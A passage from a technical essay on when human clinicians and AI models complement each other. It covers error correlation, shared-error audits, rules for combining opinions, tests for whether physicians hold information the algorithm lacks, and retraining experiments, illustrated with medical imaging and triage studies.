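Researchers who compare human and machine vision use a closely related measure. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares the share of cases on which two observers are both right or both wrong with the share expected by chance. In the audit, these shares are 86.0% and 84.4%. Dividing the excess by the largest excess possible, 1.6 / 15.6, again gives about 0.10. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that if two judges are equally accurate, and one sometimes copies the other's success or failure and otherwise answers independently, this number is the probability of copying. The clinician and the model are almost equally accurate, so they behave roughly as if one copied the other's success or failure on a tenth of the cases.

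The correlation also depends on the error rates. With rates of 9.5% and 7.5%, it would be −0.09 if the two never erred together and 0.88 if all of the model's errors were shared. Errors can't be strongly negatively correlated when both judges are accurate, or strongly positively correlated when their accuracies are very different. Comparing correlations across pairs makes sense only if the pairs have similar accuracies.

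Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence, with a stricter limit where an error could do serious harm. The example fails this test because the limit is 0.86% of cases and the 95% confidence interval for the shared errors runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Yet always choosing the better of the two answers would still remove 60 of the model's 75 errors. A hospital that wants a dependable second check has reason to care about the ratio, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much the pair could gain.

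### How much of the possible gain is luck

Independent errors at these rates would produce a possible gain of 0.075 × 0.905 = 6.8 points, more than the 6 points in the table. They would also have produced a larger possible gain in the real data, with 21.7 points instead of 12.7 in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and 15.5 instead of 8.9 in the data of Xu and colleagues. Two judges with the same knowledge who each make occasional random slips will show a possible gain, because each will be right on some cases the other gets wrong, so a large possible gain isn't evidence that they are good at different things.

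Even the excess of shared errors in the audit needs no special explanation. Suppose that one case in ten is hard, and that the clinician and the model err independently among the hard cases and among the rest.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Clinician wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 30% | 12.3% |
| All cases | 100% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

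The totals match the audit. But the model is now better on both kinds of case, so the pair has a substitute profile, and sending either kind to the clinician would lower accuracy. The possible gain of six points comes entirely from slips that nobody could predict from the case.

Software engineers found the same effect in the 1980s. As Amoei and colleagues recount, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that this happens whenever some inputs are harder than others. Mammograms probably vary in difficulty too. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, and the median human error rate on them was 62.6%.

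Repeating the judgements can help separate slips from lasting differences. If the clinician rereads the cases after forgetting them and the evaluators rerun the model, the random slips will mostly fall on different cases, while errors caused by missing knowledge will recur. Taking a majority over several answers has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues used 20 answers from the AI for each item and up to three from people. Individual people were right 43.5% of the time and majorities 49.9%, so part of the apparent human error in a single reading disappears when a second and third person read the same item.

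Another check is to compare the human-AI pair with a pair of AIs. Random slips inflate the possible gain of both pairs, so if a human adds more to an AI than another AI does, luck is a less likely explanation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* made this comparison on its held-out items. The two AI models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for human and AI errors. Choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9%, while choosing perfectly between either model's answers and the human committee's would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%. This suggests that people contributed something a second model did not, although each human answer came from a committee of three.

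Slips can still be worth catching. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to an independent second clinician, which in their example means 140 cases in 1,000. The model is right on 80 of these, so if the second clinician picks one of the two answers, the hospital beats the model alone only if that choice is right on more than 80 of the 140, or 57%. If the second clinician tends to side with the first, the hospital could easily do worse than the model alone.

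### When the accuracy profiles have to cross

The audit counts individual cases, but a hospital that wants to divide the work between the human and the algorithm needs to find kinds of case on which each is better. Donahue and colleagues model a team whose loss on each kind of case lies between its members' losses. In their model, the team can do better overall than its better member only if each member has the lower loss on some kinds of case.

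The team must also rely on the right judge in the right place. Let w be the human's weight in the decision on a given kind of case, a and h the two judges' losses there, and A and H their average losses, with A the lower. Rearranging Donahue and colleagues' condition gives

gain over the algorithm = Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × E(w).

The covariance is large if the team relies on the human mainly where the algorithm does worse. The second term is the loss from using a judge who is worse on average. In the 80/20 example, where the algorithm errs on 12% of all cases and the radiologist on 15%, sending all the rare findings to the radiologist gives a covariance of 5.6 points and a loss of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the gain is again 5 points. With the unreliable sorting step, which caught half of the rare findings and mistook a third of the common ones for rare, the covariance falls to 0.93 and the loss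 rises to 1.1, so the team does slightly worse than the algorithm. If the team gives the human the same weight on every kind of case, the covariance is zero and no gain is possible.

The two judges can complement each other even if they find the same cases hard. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the human loses 1.48 on one kind of case and 0.02 on the other, while the algorithm loses 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first kind, but the team's average loss is 0.45, below the algorithm's 0.5. The possible gain depends on how much the gap between the judges' losses varies across cases.

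Their assumptions also imply that a team can't both beat each of its members overall and improve on the human for every kind of case. It could improve on the human for every kind of case only if the algorithm did too, and then the two error profiles would not cross. A hospital should therefore check which patients do worse under the new arrangement than with the clinician alone.

All these results depend on the assumption that the team's loss lies between those of its members. Donahue and colleagues give an example that violates it, in which the human errs on 4% of cases of a certain kind, the algorithm on 6% and the team on 3%. Choosing one judge for all cases of that kind could not achieve this, but pooling their opinions can. If two judges estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray with independent errors, and each has an average squared error of 1, the average of their estimates has an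 average squared error of only 0.5, even though neither judge is better on any kind of X-ray and both always have the same weight. In the model of Amin and colleagues, someone who combines two informative opinions in the best possible way always does better than with either one alone, but it is hard to know what that way is.

### Why no fixed rule for combining opinions is safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers judges who report calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the patients a judge gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% have it. A rule turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident judge.

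To see what can go wrong, take two hospitals with 100 patients each (an invented example). The reports are the same in both.

| Radiologist's estimate | Algorithm's estimate | Patients | Sick in hospital A | Sick in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each judge is calibrated in both hospitals. The radiologist, for example, gives an estimate of 80% to 75 patients, of whom 60 are sick, and 40% to 25 patients, of whom 10 are sick. Each judge alone is right on 75 patients in either hospital. Averaging the estimates gives a yes whenever at least one judge says 80%, and so does following the more confident judge. Both methods are therefore right on the same number of patients, which is 80 in hospital B but only 60 in hospital A, 15 fewer than either judge alone.

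Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule will, in some possible setting, be less accurate than the worst of the judges, unless it always follows the same judge. They also allow an exception for a judge who is completely certain. If a calibrated judge says 0% or 100%, that answer is right whatever anyone else thinks, so one judge can safely overrule the other's obvious mistakes, which they compare to automated line calls in tennis. A judge who is 95% sure has no such guarantee, because the 95% may not hold in cases where the other judge disagrees.

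The theorem is about the worst case and assumes that nobody knows how the two judges' answers relate to the outcomes. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods either rely on independent errors, as jury theorems do, or learn from joint data. A paired audit provides joint data. In hospital A, the audit would show that patients on whom the judges disagree are healthy and that patients to whom both give 40% are sick, so the hospital could get all 100 right. Pooling can therefore exceed the possible gain, which is a limit on routing, since even a perfect choice between two yes-or-no answers would be wrong for the ten patients both judges got wrong. Evaluators should therefore record each judge's stated probability or confidence along with whether the answer was right.

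### What a given correlation rules out

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked how similar the two judges may be before combining them stops paying. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories. In their model, each judge gives every category a score, and the right category scores higher on average by an amount that measures the judge's ability. Write a for the human's ability, b for the machine's, σ for the noise in the scores (taken to be equal for both) and ρ for the correlation between the two judges' noise. The accuracy of the best combination then increases with

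(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (σ²(1 − ρ²)).

The corresponding quantity for the human alone is a²/σ². Subtracting it leaves (b − ρa)² / (σ²(1 − ρ²)), which is never negative and is zero only if ρ = b/a. In this model, the ideal combination therefore beats the better judge at almost every correlation. Combining two equally able judges yields a gain at any correlation below 1.

The authors nevertheless report a fairly narrow range in which complementarity occurs, because they define it differently. They call a human and a machine complementary if the pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This is the right test for a hospital deciding whether its second reader should be a person or a program. The authors estimated correlations of around 0.4 between people and machines, 0.7 between people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between machines. Under their formula, with the values they used to draw the range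 (0.33, 0.62 and 0.71), the machine's ability must be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the human's. If people's and machines' scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4 times.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a much stricter limit. They say that no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge once the correlation between the judges' errors reaches a threshold, which they put at 0.8 for two judges who are both 80% accurate. Their derivation is flawed. For judges of equal accuracy p, their formula for the threshold reduces to p²/(1 − p), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. No correlation can exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules out nothing. A footnote limits the formula to judges who are barely better than chance, but the worked examples use accuracies of 75% and 80%. Their formula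 for the largest achievable gain also gives 25 points for two judges who answer by independent coin tosses, a gain no rule could achieve.

Their own model allows a counterexample. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and the signals behind their answers have a correlation of 0.98. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.86, above the supposed limit, but averaging the two signals still raises accuracy to about 80.1%. Always picking the right answer when either judge gives it would add about 2.2 points over one judge alone, because for two judges with the same error rate e the possible gain is e(1 − e)(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between their errors.

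Guo and colleagues also compared 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. This fits the more modest conclusion that the gain shrinks as the errors overlap more and is often too small to matter when they overlap heavily.

Peng and colleagues assume no knowledge of how the judges' errors are related. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a little such knowledge can guarantee an improvement. Their decision-maker can compare the AI's numerical predictions with their own as often as they like, but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. Suppose they follow it to at least some minimum degree, and the AI's errors have a zero or negative correlation with the human's. Then a cautious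 rule is certain to do better than the human alone. The rule removes from the AI's prediction whatever the human's prediction already implies and adds a small multiple of the remainder to the human's prediction. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the overlap is small compared with the AI's minimum quality and the human's noise.

This guarantees only an improvement on the human, who may be the worse judge, so it falls short of complementarity. The condition also applies only when people don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder prove that if they do know, any AI prediction that adds something to their own is useful, whatever the sign of the correlation. They found that the errors of people and an LLM were positively correlated, at 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. Of the several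 prompts they tried to make the LLM's errors differ from people's, only one produced a negative correlation, and only on the experiments. There the cautious rule reduced the squared error from 0.0052 for the human's recalibrated predictions to 0.0049.

### How the counts can mislead

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report real counts for all four cells in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. They studied 454 women who had been treated for cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other, using biopsies or surgical specimens as the reference standard. On the mammograms, an AI and the radiologists both found 205 of the cancers, the AI alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. The AI found more cancers overall (59.7% against 53.5%), so the possible gain over the AI alone was the 38 cancers that only the AI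 missed, or 8.4 percentage points. The correlation between the AI's misses and the radiologists' misses was about 0.54.

These figures cover only women who had cancer, so they leave out false alarms. The AI also flagged 28 of 454 women without cancer, and the radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative. Recalling every woman flagged by the AI or the radiologists would find the extra cancers, but it would also mean recalling every woman whom either flagged wrongly.

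Jung and colleagues then compared six traits across the groups. Of the women whose cancers only the radiologists found, 68% had had breast-conserving surgery, compared with 41% of those whose cancers only the AI found (p = 0.025 across the three groups). But even if none of the six traits truly differed between the groups, there would be roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one would reach p = 0.025.

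The danger grows with the number of ways to divide the cases. If two judges each err at random on 10% of 1,000 cases, and evaluators sort the cases into 20 kinds of 50, each judge will look better on some kinds by luck alone. If the evaluators then assign each kind to whichever judge did better on it, the errors will seem to fall from about 100 to about 76, but on the next 1,000 cases they will return to about 100. To avoid this, evaluators can define the kinds before scoring anything, or choose them using one part of the cases and measure the gain on the rest.

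A pattern found afterwards may also be real but useless for routing. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either an AI or human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed (p = 0.0014). Even with so few cases, this is stronger evidence than there was for the surgery pattern, but a hospital can't use it to decide which cases go to a radiologist, because a cancer's size isn't known until the cancer is found.

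Small samples are a problem even when the cases aren't subdivided. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the clinician alone errs on 80 cases and the model alone on 60. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eleven, so 1,000 cases are too few to tell which judge is better. The possible gain of 6 points has a confidence interval of about 4.7 to 7.6. Shared errors are even rarer. To pass the audit, a pair's whole confidence interval must lie below the limit, which at 1,000 cases means at most two shared errors, when seven would be expected if the errors were independent. A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and 60% of the time with 20,000. Klein and colleagues found similar problems in vision research, where the confidence interval for a typical overlap score is still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and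 wider for judges who are nearly always right.

What counts as an error also depends on who judges. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI and the original radiology reports disagreed in some way on 546 of 650 scans. Another chest radiologist reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two. The AI may have been wrong nearly every time, or a reviewer with the same training may have overlooked the same things as the first radiologist. Without biopsies or later scans, it is impossible to tell which.

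Errors in such a standard don't cancel out. Suppose that radiologists overlook the same 30 faint fractures in 1,000 scans and that the algorithm detects 20 of them. Later scans would show that only the radiologist was wrong on those 20 and that both were wrong on the other 10. A panel of radiologists would miss all 30, so it would count only the algorithm as wrong on the 20 and both as right on the 10. The cases in which the algorithm helps most would be recorded as its mistakes, and the shared errors wouldn't be recorded at all.

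The number of errors recorded also depends on the unit of scoring. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes five breasts with eight malignant lesions between them. The AI was right to recall all five breasts, but it would have missed five of the eight lesions if scored by lesion.

### Different causes, same table

Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be better at recognising the distortions that breast-conserving surgery leaves. But the new cancers were in the other breast, so scars can't be the whole explanation. The AI worked without earlier mammograms or clinical information. If the radiologists had either, they may have found some of the 38 cancers by noticing a change since the last examination. The AI may also have been trained on too few mammograms of women with this history to learn how to read them, which would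 produce the same count of 38.

A paired audit narrows the possibilities by giving both judges the same information, but evaluators can only pass on what somebody wrote down, and a clinician at the bedside also sees how ill the patient looks. Suppose the 60 cases that only the model gets wrong all involve a side effect of one drug. In one hospital, the evaluators left the list of medicines out of the text they gave the model. In another, they included the list, but the model had never learned that the drug causes those symptoms. The clinicians recognise the side effect in both hospitals, and both sets of evaluators record the same counts of 845, 80, 60 and 15.

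## Testing whether the human has information the algorithm lacks

Suppose two patients come to an emergency room with identical records. Any algorithm that uses only the records gives both the same prediction, however many patients it has learned from. If a physician does better than chance at telling which patient in such a pair is in danger, the physician knows something that isn't in the records.

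Rohan Alur and colleagues at MIT and Yale's medical school built a statistical test on this idea in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They studied 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding whom physicians at three hospitals had admitted or sent home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool for such patients, combines nine recorded facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient then had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of going home.

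By this standard the physicians did worse than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and they were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients in danger, compared with the physicians' 99%.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

To run the test, a researcher pairs patients whose nine facts match, tosses a coin for each pair, and swaps the physicians' two decisions if it lands heads. If the physicians know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, luck determines which of two matched patients they admitted, so the shuffled decisions should contain about as many errors as the real ones. The researcher repeats the shuffle a thousand times, and the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with fewer errors than the real decisions.

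Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if they admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 exactly matched pairs, and in 42 of those the physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome. Choosing at random would do that well about once in 18 billion tries. The physicians may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but don't count towards the score.

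This is strong evidence that the physicians' decisions carried extra information, but it doesn't show that the information was very useful, since it affected only 44 pairs in 1,000. The definition of an adverse outcome may also have made the physicians look better than they were. An admitted patient counted as an adverse outcome if a specialist treated the bleeding urgently. A patient who went home with the same bleeding and recovered, or who later went to a different hospital system, counted as correctly discharged. If a physician admitted one of two patients in equal danger and sent the other home, the recorded outcomes could therefore make that choice look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that their data largely avoid this kind of problem, because the specialist who decides on treatment is not the physician who decided on admission, and because the data include most returns to hospital.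 That reduces the bias but probably doesn't remove it.

Two patients' records may also be identical only because of how the hospital codes them. The score sorts haemoglobin and three other measurements into bands, so a physician may have seen a difference between two patients that is missing from their coded records. When the researchers matched patients on the raw measurements, the physicians were right in 36 of 42 informative pairs. The bands therefore explain little of the result, although no two patients matched exactly on the raw measurements.

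Inexact matches can produce false evidence of private information. In one simulation, an expert used only three recorded facts and had no private information. When the researchers paired all 500 simulated cases, however dissimilar, the test gave a false positive every time. Swapping a competent judge's opinions between dissimilar cases makes them less accurate, even if the judge used only the recorded facts.

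In another simulation, the expert knew a fact that the algorithm didn't, but used it so crudely that the expert's average squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 against 1.33). The test still detected the extra information in 94% of runs. When the researchers also matched cases on that fact, the test gave a positive result in only 3% of runs, about what chance alone would produce. A hospital could similarly record who takes blood thinners and match patients on that as well. If the physicians then no longer chose better than chance, the hospital would have found the missing information.

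The test needs a lot of data. A hospital needs about 150 informative pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an expert who picks the right patient in 60% of such pairs. If informative pairs are as common as in the triage data, getting that many would take about 3,400 matched pairs.

### Cases that no model in a class can tell apart

Exact matching is hopeless for X-rays, since no two are identical. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues replace identical cases with cases that look the same to a chosen class of models. The class, F, might be all the models that a hospital could afford to run, or all decision trees up to a certain size. With X for the data that the models receive and Y for the outcome, a group of cases S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

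|Cov( f(X), Y | X in S )| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. The covariance measures how far a model's predictions rise and fall with the outcome. Within such a group the data may differ from case to case, but no model in the class can use the differences to say who is sick. All the models may know that the group as a whole is at high risk.

A multicalibrated partition sorts all the cases into groups of this kind. If the class consists of a few fixed models, one can put two cases in the same group whenever each model gives both the same prediction. For larger classes, the researchers use an algorithm by Globus-Harris and colleagues that starts from a rough prediction for each case. Among cases with similar predictions, it looks for a model in the class that would do better, uses that model to correct the predictions, and repeats this until no model improves them. Cases with similar final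 predictions then form the groups.

The method uses the human's opinion, Ŷ, only at this step. Within each group, it fits a simple regression of the outcome on Ŷ using past cases. For a new case, it finds the case's group and applies that group's regression to the human's opinion. If the opinion has no linear relation to the outcome in that group, the regression gives it a weight of zero and predicts the group's average outcome.

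Alur and colleagues prove that, within every group and for every model f in the class,

error with the human's opinion + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α,

where the errors are average squared errors. There is a short way to see why. Within a group,

E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, Y) + (mean of Y − mean of f)².

Var(Y) is the error from predicting the group's average for everyone. Only the covariance term can bring a model's error below that, and by at most 2α. Regressing Y on the human's opinion, Ŷ, reduces the error below Var(Y) by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance.

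For example, suppose 100 scans come from 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, and every model gives every scan the same prediction. The best such prediction is 50%, with an error of 0.25. A radiologist flags 50 of the scans, 40 of them from sick patients. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The regression predicts 80% for flagged scans and 20% for the others, which lowers the error by exactly 0.09, to 0.16. If the radiologist flagged only 20 scans, 18 of them from sick patients, the guaranteed improvement would be 0.026 and the actual improvement 0.04.

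The guarantee promises an improvement only if 4 Cov² is greater than 2α, where α is the tolerance, so the covariance must exceed √(α/2). With a covariance of 0.15, a tolerance of 0.045 cancels the guaranteed improvement. A second theorem, for models that answer yes or no, has the same threshold. If the covariance in a group exceeds it, no model in the class can account for everything that the human's opinion reveals about the outcome in that group. In practice, Alur and colleagues can't always verify that their groups meet the condition, and they estimate the covariance from limited samples.

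### Radiologists on 148 X-rays

Alur and colleagues tried the method on eight leading models from a public competition in reading chest X-rays. The models were trained on 224,316 X-rays and tested on 500. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the reference standard, and three other radiologists were compared with the models. Over all 500 scans, the researchers found no significant difference between these radiologists and the models.

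They then divided the scans into two groups according to the models' answers. In one group of 148 scans, 29.6% of the total, all eight models classified the scans as positive every time. This is the group in which human judgement helped, as the radiologists recognised between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients and the models recognised none. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so we can count what each radiologist would have changed.

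| Whose answer the hospital follows | False alarms avoided | Sick patients missed | Scans right, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Handing these scans to a radiologist would therefore have gained one correct answer or lost nine. Alur and colleagues measure performance by correlation with the reference standard. This correlation is zero for any judge who gives everyone the same answer, so all three radiologists beat every model on it. The radiologists' opinions did contain information. When radiologist 1 said "positive", 79% of the patients had the condition, compared with 49% when radiologist 1 said "negative". A hospital could use that difference to decide whom to examine again, but the difference is too small to justify simply following the radiologist.

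The results were similar for two other conditions, pleural effusion and consolidation. The pattern also looked similar for cardiomegaly and oedema, but there were too few cases to be sure.

### When a narrow class hides a failure to learn

The test came out positive even though these radiologists saw only the X-ray and had no contextual information, such as the patient's history or appearance.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who passes the test may only be following a rule that isn't in the class. The class here was very narrow, consisting of eight yes-or-no answers. A scan that a model barely flagged therefore counted the same as one it flagged with high confidence, and the models' confidence might have separated some of the 148 patients. The models may also have failed to learn some sign of a healthy lung, or the three radiologists may have agreed with the panel partly because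 both groups had learned the same habits. None of these would be a lasting reason to keep a radiologist on such scans.

The covariance of 0.15 in the invented group of 100 scans has the same ambiguity. The radiologist may be flagging patients with a certain history, or scans with a sign the models haven't learned. A hospital can find out which by changing one thing at a time, either adding models that can read the sign or keeping the same kind of model and adding the history to its data.

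| Source of the radiologist's lead | Covariance at first | After adding models that read the sign | After adding the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign in the scan | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The patient's history | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the radiologist's information comes from the sign, the new models split the group into 50 scans with an 80% risk and 50 with a 20% risk. The radiologist gives the same answer for every scan in each half, so the opinion adds nothing to the models' split. If the information comes from the history, no way of reading the scan splits the group usefully, and the radiologist's opinion stays as informative as before. Adding the history to the data does split the group, if the models can use it.

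Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, widened the class in this way for the triage patients.

| What the patients in a group have in common | Groups | What could not replace the physician, if the physician can still tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The same Glasgow-Blatchford score | At most 24 | The score by itself |
| No decision tree of up to three levels can separate them | 7 | Any such tree, even one that uses the score |
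| The same nine recorded facts | 669 | Any algorithm that uses only those facts |

The physicians' decisions remained informative at most values of the score and within the groups that no small tree could separate. Within the 669 groups of identical records, the evidence is only suggestive because most groups contain only a few patients. The swapping test avoids this problem by pooling all the pairs, but as a result it can't show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion.

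The seven groups can also be used to estimate how much the physician's information improves predictions. On 724 patients held back for testing, predicting each group's average gave a squared error of 0.1442. Adding the physician's decision lowered it to 0.1362, an improvement of about 6% that wasn't statistically significant. Most of the benefit may be concentrated in a few patients. Alur and colleagues describe a rule that consults the physician in only one of the seven groups and makes 86% of the decisions automatically. It would have needlessly admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, whereas physicians admitted 77.0% of them. But it would have identified only 97.4% of the patients in danger, below the minimum of 99% that guidelines recommend.

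The bottom row of the table is the limit of this process, where the class would contain every possible function of the record, including the best prediction from it. The covariance of that prediction with the outcome equals its own variance, so at zero tolerance the prediction would have to be the same for everyone in a group. There would be nothing left to learn from the record within the group, and an opinion that still followed the outcome would have to rest on facts from outside the record. Short of that limit, if the opinion's covariance with the outcome disappears when the class grows, the earlier models had failed to learn something, but if it persists, the cause may be missing information or a rule that even the larger class can't express.

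Alur and colleagues suggest a way to get a firmer answer without using every possible function. People can carry out only fairly simple calculations, so the class could consist of all the rules a person could follow. If no rule in that class can reproduce an expert's predictions, the expert must have outside information. The argument is sound if we know which rules people can follow. For triage from nine facts, small decision trees may come close to covering those rules. For reading X-rays they clearly don't, because a radiologist takes in shapes and textures that nobody knows how to describe with a short rule.

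Whether the human has extra information also depends on what data the algorithm is given. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models received 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. A predictor built from trees of up to five levels was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. Yet the human guesses added information within each of the three sets of photographs whose members the trees could not tell apart. The 33 facts left out something the participants had noticed. It was presumably visible in the photographs, so a model that worked from the images themselves might learn to use it.

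### Measuring how much each one adds

The tests so far mainly show that the human adds something. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much, in whatever units matter for the decision. It uses the quantity v(A, H) − v(A) from the economics of signals, where A is the algorithm's prediction and H is the human's opinion. To estimate it, a researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from the algorithm's prediction alone and another to predict it from both opinions, chooses the best decision under each, and compares the payoffs on fresh cases. In the invented group of 100 scans, with squared error as the penalty, the answer is again 0.09. Unlike the covariance, the measure also captures nonlinear relationships, and the human's opinion can be a written report. Swapping A and H gives the value the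 algorithm adds to the human.

Guo and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays, using five image models and the radiologists' original reports. Their reference standard was the result of two blood tests, so the radiologists could not gain an advantage by sharing the habits of a panel. The reports and each of the five models added information to each other. But a comparison with a single model's prediction uses the narrowest possible class of predictors. These models were trained on only 12,228 X-rays, about a twentieth as many as the eight competition models, so some of what the reports added may have been visible in the scans. The rest may have come from what radiologists learn in ordinary hospital work, such as the reason for the scan.

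An experiment in the same work shows that the measure can easily count a failure to learn as extra information. The researchers asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six facts about each house. They disguised two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales. One model used all six facts and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate. Compared with the best use of people's own guesses, ideal use of the first model's predictions would have reduced the average percentage error by a further 4.6 points, and ideal use of the second's by 2.0 points. Yet the participants saw the same six facts as the first model and only needed to know what two of them meant, which the researchers could have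 explained in a sentence.

The difference between the models was also much smaller when people used their predictions. People who saw the first model's predictions reduced their error by 6.2 points from their unaided guesses, and people who saw the second model's reduced it by 6.0. The reduction with the first model was 6.9 points when the display also highlighted the facts that gave its prediction the most value beyond what people already knew.

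The measure is more useful for diagnosis when researchers apply it to one fact at a time and know who had access to that fact. Guo and colleagues did this with videos that were either genuine or altered by software (deepfakes). An AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the available information on which videos were fake, and people's judgements contained about 15%. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's judgements more than the AI's predictions, while knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin would have improved the AI's predictions more. Both facts were visible in the videos, so the people and the AI both had access to them. The people hadn't made full use of the flicker, and the AI hadn't learned to take account of skin colour, so training might correct either problem.

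## Testing whether the gap closes with better learning

The most direct way to test whether better training would remove a judge's weakness is to train the judge better and measure its accuracy again. Suppose a hospital's algorithm does badly on rare findings. The hospital improves how the algorithm learns, keeps its input the same, and redraws the accuracy profiles of the algorithm and the radiologist on new cases. If the algorithm now matches the radiologist, still using only the scan, then the scan contained the information it needed, and its earlier weakness was a failure to learn.

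Only the information available at the moment of judgement has to stay fixed, so training can use anything. Radiologists often know a patient's history when they write a report, but an algorithm trained on old reports still has no extra facts about a new patient if it judges from the scan alone. If the hospital adds blood tests to the input while it collects more examples, it won't know which change helped.

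A failed attempt to close the gap proves much less than a successful one. Suppose an algorithm is right on 60% of rare findings and a radiologist on 85%. The table shows the algorithm's accuracy after each of four changes, depending on what was wrong with it. The figures are invented, and real problems usually occur together.

| Change | Too few examples | Model too simple | Wrong labels | Deciding fact not in the scan |
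|---|---|---|---|---|
| More scans, labelled the same way | 85% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A more flexible model | 60% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Labels from biopsies instead of opinions | 60% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Patient's history added to the input | 60% | 60% | 60% | 85% |

Collecting more scans, with no other change, helps in only one of the four situations, and in two of the other three the algorithm could still have learned to match the radiologist. Even if the first three changes each fail separately, a combination might work, since a flexible model often needs more scans before it outperforms a simple one. If only the last change closes the gap, the case for missing information becomes much stronger. It still isn't certain, because a fact in the history may be correlated with a sign in the scan that the algorithm never learned.

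If an attempt to close the gap fails, a learning curve can indicate whether more data would help. The hospital trains the algorithm on a quarter of its rare scans, then half, then all of them. If accuracy rises from 60% to 66% to 72%, more scans will probably improve it further. If it stays near 60%, more scans of the same kind probably won't help this model, and the next thing to change is the model or the labels. Another experiment takes less computation because it keeps most of the model and retrains only the last step, as *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) does with two models of abdominal CT scans. If that closes the gap, the model could already detect the relevant sign and lacked only the link between that sign and the diagnosis.

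Retraining can also move the algorithm's cutoff for calling a scan abnormal, so the hospital should choose the cutoff again, using cases it leaves out of the final comparison.

### The same reports, used in different ways

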